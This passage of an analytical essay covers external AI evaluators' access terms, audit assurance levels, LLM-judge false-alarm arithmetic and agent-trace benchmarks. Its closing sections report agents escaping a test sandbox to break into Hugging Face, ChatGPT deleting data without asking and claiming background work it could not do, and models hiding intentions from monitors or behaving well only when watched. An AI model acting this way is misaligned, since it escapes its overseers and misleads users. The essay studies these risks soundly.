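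Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one reason not to rely on testing the finished model. It adds that a model can do damage inside the company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures. Apollo therefore wants to study training and real internal use. This is closer to the daily work of Arize's customers, who read records of what agents did in real work.

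### Who may redact, delay or veto

Studying a developer's internal records requires the developer's permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. 春夏冬 reports that their access excludes, among other things, customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak it by accident.

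Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier see only what a narrow study needs and must get Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR has the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. METR may say what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

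These terms are an improvement. An earlier agreement gave Anthropic both a veto and the right to redact anything in the review METR published on October 20. Anthropic used neither, even though METR wrote that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and that Anthropic's methods could not be relied on to detect a high risk. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the acceleration study, which began in August. That right was broader than the new categories allow.

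OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It covers four assessors, each with a defined task. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The assessors' own announcements give more detail.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
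- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It chooses its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it takes no payment, that OpenAI must approve its staff, and that it may not publish results about models OpenAI keeps for internal use.
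- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The ban on publishing about internal models amounts to a veto over one subject, which is an important one if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. But Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic.

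Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses not to revoke. METR has disclosed these ties, and its published criticism suggests that they haven't made it timid. But the essay is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

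### Audits and levels of assurance

The law has started to supply some of that authority. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits. California's SB 53 relies instead on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. The Illinois requirement does not apply to the furniture shop, which trains no frontier models.

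In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors yet have anything to measure against. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, points out that developers seldom make standard claims that anyone could verify, and that no settled method can show whether a model would try to escape human control. If that is still true in 2028, an Illinois auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without learning whether those procedures work.

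In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits, proposes grading them on four AI Assurance Levels. The levels run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

A monitoring tool alone does not reach AAL-1, because every level requires verification by a third party. If a developer recorded all its internal agents with Phoenix, an outside auditor who could choose which traces to read would have useful evidence for a limited audit. AAL-4 would require much more than continuous monitoring, because the auditor would also have to know that nobody had altered the traces or left an agent out. An auditor cannot tell from Arize's data whether the record is complete, since an agent that nobody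 has connected sends no spans to Arize.

### Cases near the boundary

Some frontier-risk evaluators are for-profit companies and some nonprofits make tools, so profit status does not separate the two groups. Goodfire is a company that does both kinds of work, and it will use its own commercial platform at OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. The consultancy Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic says that such money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Among nonprofits, Transluce lists Docent, which helps people analyse the behaviour of agents, as a product on its website.

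Their methods don't separate the two groups either. The UK institute's Inspect is a free, open-source framework for testing models. Its user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them and a way of scoring the results, much as an engineer does with Phoenix. The furniture shop could test its refund agent with Inspect, and a frontier-risk evaluator could store its transcripts in Phoenix.

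The best way to distinguish these organizations is by independence, defined as the ability to reach a conclusion the examined company dislikes and tell other people. METR can do this at Anthropic, within the limits on evidence. Patronus sells frontier developers simulated environments for training and testing models, which they may use as they please, and the scores belong to the buyer. Goodfire falls somewhere in between, since it plans to publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Accenture's position will depend on whether it publishes findings that Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

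Independence alone does not make someone a frontier-risk evaluator. An accounting firm could independently audit the shop's refunds, and the audit might reassure the bank, but it would not show whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

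## What commercial tools add to AI safety and what they leave out

The argument that tools like Arize's make AI safer is about the ordinary harms that products already in use cause, such as lost money, lost data and bad advice. It has four steps.

1. AI applications in use cause real harm.
2. Much of that harm leaves signs in traces.
3. Tracing and evaluation tools make those signs cheaper to find, and the faults behind them cheaper to fix.
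4. Companies act on what they find, so harm falls.

OpenAI's review of real ChatGPT conversations supports the first two steps. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't specify whether to clear certain cells or remove entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed the rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. An engineer can see what went wrong because the conversation contains both the ambiguous request and the destructive code. But the loss came to light only because the user returned to complain; otherwise, the record would have ended with a plausible macro.

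Real use also reveals failures that pre-release tests did not cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened when staff tried out a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before letting some staff use the model again.

The saving in the third step is large, at least for finding faults. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people took 30 to 40 minutes to mark the errors in each agent trace, at a cost of $12.66. At that price, having people read the 500,000 monthly traces in Langfuse's pricing example would cost $6.3 million, against $7,500 for LangChain's error-finding judge. TRAIL's traces are unusually long, but even if ordinary ones cost a tenth as much to read, people would cost about 84 times as much as the judge. The judge is worse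 than people at finding errors, and an engineer still has to fix the ones it finds.

There is less evidence for the last step. A company can record every run without reviewing any of them, or review them and postpone fixes. The best test would compare losses at similar companies with and without these tools, but no such comparison seems to be public.

The European Union's AI Act is based on much the same reasoning. Systems it classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use (European Commission, *Article 72*). The purpose is for providers to learn from experience and correct faults in time (European Commission, *Recital 155*).

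These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review says stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Commission must publish a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, which could leave providers of stand-alone systems only three months to use it.

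The law gives lenders and recruitment firms a reason to buy tracing software, but it is weak evidence that the software prevents harm, because it shows only that legislators expected records to help. The law requires logs and monitoring but not LLM judges, so a company could comply with a much simpler tool than AX. The furniture shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

### Problems nobody thought to check

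An evaluator that checks refunds against the shop's policy will not detect that the agent has started giving one customer another customer's address. More generally, NAND Research says that good evaluation depends heavily on criteria written for the field and on constant tuning. *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations* (Weston, 2026) reports Arize co-founder Aparna Dhinakaran as saying that evaluation now involves measuring the quality of responses, not just whether they are right or wrong. That widens what an evaluator can score, but somebody at the shop still has to decide what counts as quality.

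OpenAI's review partly answers this, because its judges worked without a list of known failures. They looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The judges then grouped similar cases and found patterns, such as ChatGPT promising to work in the background when it had no way to do so.

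This method would have missed the refund that went wrong, because the customer received $400 and a courteous apology and had every reason to be pleased. A search that starts from unhappy users tends to miss harm to anyone outside the conversation. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT polished a message pressing another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged it only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

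Traces are more useful here than evaluators. If the shop learns in June that its agent has been leaking addresses, it can write a new evaluator and run it over May's traces to find the customers affected, which it could not do if it had kept only the earlier evaluators' scores.

### When the judge is wrong

Even with the right criteria, a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop's agent completes 100,000 runs, of which 1% are bad, and the judge catches 90% of the bad runs but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It will catch 900 bad runs and miss 100. It will also flag 4,950 good runs, so about 15% of its 5,850 alarms will be right.

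If p is the share of runs that are bad, c the share of bad runs the judge catches, and f the share of good runs it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f). When bad runs are rare, f matters far more than c. The table shows the share of correct alarms under different assumptions.

| 100,000 runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct | Bad runs missed |
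|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% bad, 5% of good runs flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 100 |
| 1% bad, 0.5% of good runs flagged | 900 | 495 | 65% | 100 |
| 0.1% bad, 5% of good runs flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 10 |
| As in the top row, but a second judge checks each alarm | 810 | 248 | 77% | 190 |

The last row assumes that the second judge has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Two judges built on similar models will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

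A judge can be worth having even if 85% of its alarms are false. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of the 5,850 alarms, they would find 900 bad runs in 195 hours. If they spent the same time on randomly chosen runs, they would find about 58. Treating the alarm rate as the failure rate is a bigger problem, because the dashboard would show 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. A team that has checked the judge against human reviewers can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate: (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1%. The correction fails if the judge's error rates have changed since the check.

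TRAIL, a benchmark Patronus published in May 2025, tests whether a judge model can find each error in a trace, name the span where it occurred and assign it to one of more than 20 categories. This is harder than detecting that something went wrong. The benchmark has 148 traces, recorded in Arize's OpenInference format, from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors in them. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and type of 18% of errors on the research traces and 5% on the software traces, or 11% overall. The software traces were too long for three of the eight models tested to process.

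A year later, a newer model used in the same way did no better. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave whole traces to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 14.6% on the research traces and 1.4% on the software traces. They then had the same model assess each span separately, checking, for example, whether the reasoning was sound and whether a tool call had achieved its purpose. They also added a check of the whole run for problems such as pointless repetition. With these changes, the scores rose to about 62% and 64%.

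One of their examples shows why both checks help. An agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video, failed, and made them up. Both checks caught the invented figures. The span-by-span check also found a badly formed tool call that the whole-run check had missed. The whole-run check also found that the agent had retrieved no relevant evidence and kept repeating a failed approach, which was not obvious from any single span.

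The paper comes from Deepchecks, which has a commercial interest in the result, and its headline score is more lenient than it sounds. Madvil and colleagues define it as the share of reported errors that match a human's marking, so a cautious judge could score well while missing many errors. TRAIL also provides little evidence about false alarms on good runs, because all but four of its traces contain at least one error. Neither set of scores should worry the furniture shop much, because its five-span trace is much smaller than TRAIL's, which average hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the shop mainly needs to know that a refund was wrong.

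### Results that stay private

Deployers keep their own results, so a shop that finds its agent has been misleading customers about their refund rights can fix the agent without telling anyone. The fix would not help the customers already misled, and other shops using the same model would have to find the problem themselves.

Results that a company keeps private still prevent harm when the company acts on them. A furniture shop has good commercial reasons to stop overpaying refunds, but weaker ones to stop underpaying them. Self-interest is therefore a stronger motive to fix mistakes that hurt the company, and outside pressure matters more when mistakes hurt someone else.

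For high-risk systems in Europe, some of that pressure will come from the law. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers must do once the postponed rules apply. They must monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and cooperate with the authorities. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately, so a lender that found one in its traces would have to tell the provider and the regulators, though not the public.

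These duties depend on good records. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most mid-sized companies have rules on keeping records but often cannot prove that the rules cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. LangSmith's hosted service stores logs for at most 180 days, just short of six calendar months, so a lender that kept its logs only there would need to save copies elsewhere.

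### Safer or only more capable

The feedback that helps a team remove faults also makes its agent more capable and quicker to release. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this worry. Its title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress in safety.

They tested how easily this could happen. They combined each model's results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to capture the most variation between models. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on various safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used as a measure of alignment with human preferences, the correlation with capability across chat models was 79%, higher than the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves, about 68%. They recommend that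 anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

Much of what Arize's customers measure would probably correlate highly with general capability too. A model that reads order records more accurately will pay fewer wrong refunds, which saves the shop its $360 even if nobody would call it a safety breakthrough. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems tend to cause fewer accidents, but warn that such systems could do more damage if used maliciously. Their finding is a good reason to distrust a vendor that presents every rise in an evaluation score as a gain in safety, but it doesn't show that such rises are worthless.

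Faster deployment is the more serious problem. If better tools halve the share of bad runs from 1% to 0.5%, and the shop responds by tripling the agent's work from 100,000 runs to 300,000, bad runs rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Whether customers are worse off depends on who handled the extra 200,000 cases before, and how well.

Later work offers two replies. The Deepchecks result came from using the same model differently, so at least some progress in oversight doesn't need a stronger model. Stronger models can also be better overseers. In OpenAI's review, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Neither reply settles the matter, because better diagnosis also helps teams improve the agent, and the agents under review are getting stronger too.

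Feedback can also slow a release, as it did when OpenAI paused its long-running model. Mowshowitz welcomes the pause but thinks what happens next matters more. He argues that learning from failures in use can work if it leads to the underlying problem, but that a developer that only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". A deployer that rents its model is especially likely to patch symptoms, because it can change the prompt, tools and permissions but usually not the training that produced the behaviour.

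Simulated environments of the kind Patronus now sells are the hardest to defend as safety products. A developer who uses the score as a reward in training is buying the environment to make an agent more capable. But an environment could also reward an agent for asking before it deletes data or for admitting that it overpaid a customer. To find out which kind it is getting, a buyer could use the method from *Safetywashing* and run the environment on models of different strengths. If the scores simply rise with general capability, the environment is mainly a capability product.

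### Monitoring inside frontier developers

Frontier developers now monitor their own agents in ways that Arize's customers would recognise. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The higher layers are, in order, a reviewer model, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and people who can respond. The reviewer does roughly the job of an LLM judge. Later layers can filter out false alarms, much as the second judge does in the table, but each can also dismiss a real problem.

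An incident in July 2026 shows how such monitoring could help. Agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own report, in which the company concludes that its current monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and about its own monitor.

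Running the monitor everywhere would not make it reliable. AINews reports that a monitor OpenAI introduced in March caught every case staff had reported, and others. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because staff can report only the cases they notice. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers later found gaps in the company's internal monitoring.

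The methods carry over less well as the harm becomes rarer and more severe. If one run in a million involved serious sabotage, the judge in the example would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million runs and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the sabotage. The shop can tolerate 100 missed refunds and correct them later, but a developer may have no chance to correct an agent that has copied itself to another company's servers. This is a reason to prevent dangerous actions as well as record them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside training models to behave well, confining them and blocking some of their actions.

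The agent may also have a reason to mislead whoever reads the record. The record showed that the refund agent had misread a price, but a model trying to avoid detection might leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. Monitoring real work partly avoids the problem of models recognising tests, but it doesn't help if a model behaves well only when it believes it is being watched. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for passing the monitor may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

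A model's written reasoning may become less informative even without any intent to hide it. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newly released Astra model seemed to do less of its thinking in visible text, which gave researchers less to examine. OpenAI can recover some of what the text leaves out by putting probes inside its own models, but a deployer that rents such a model usually cannot. The deployer's traces will still contain the agent's tool calls and replies, but less of the reasoning behind them.
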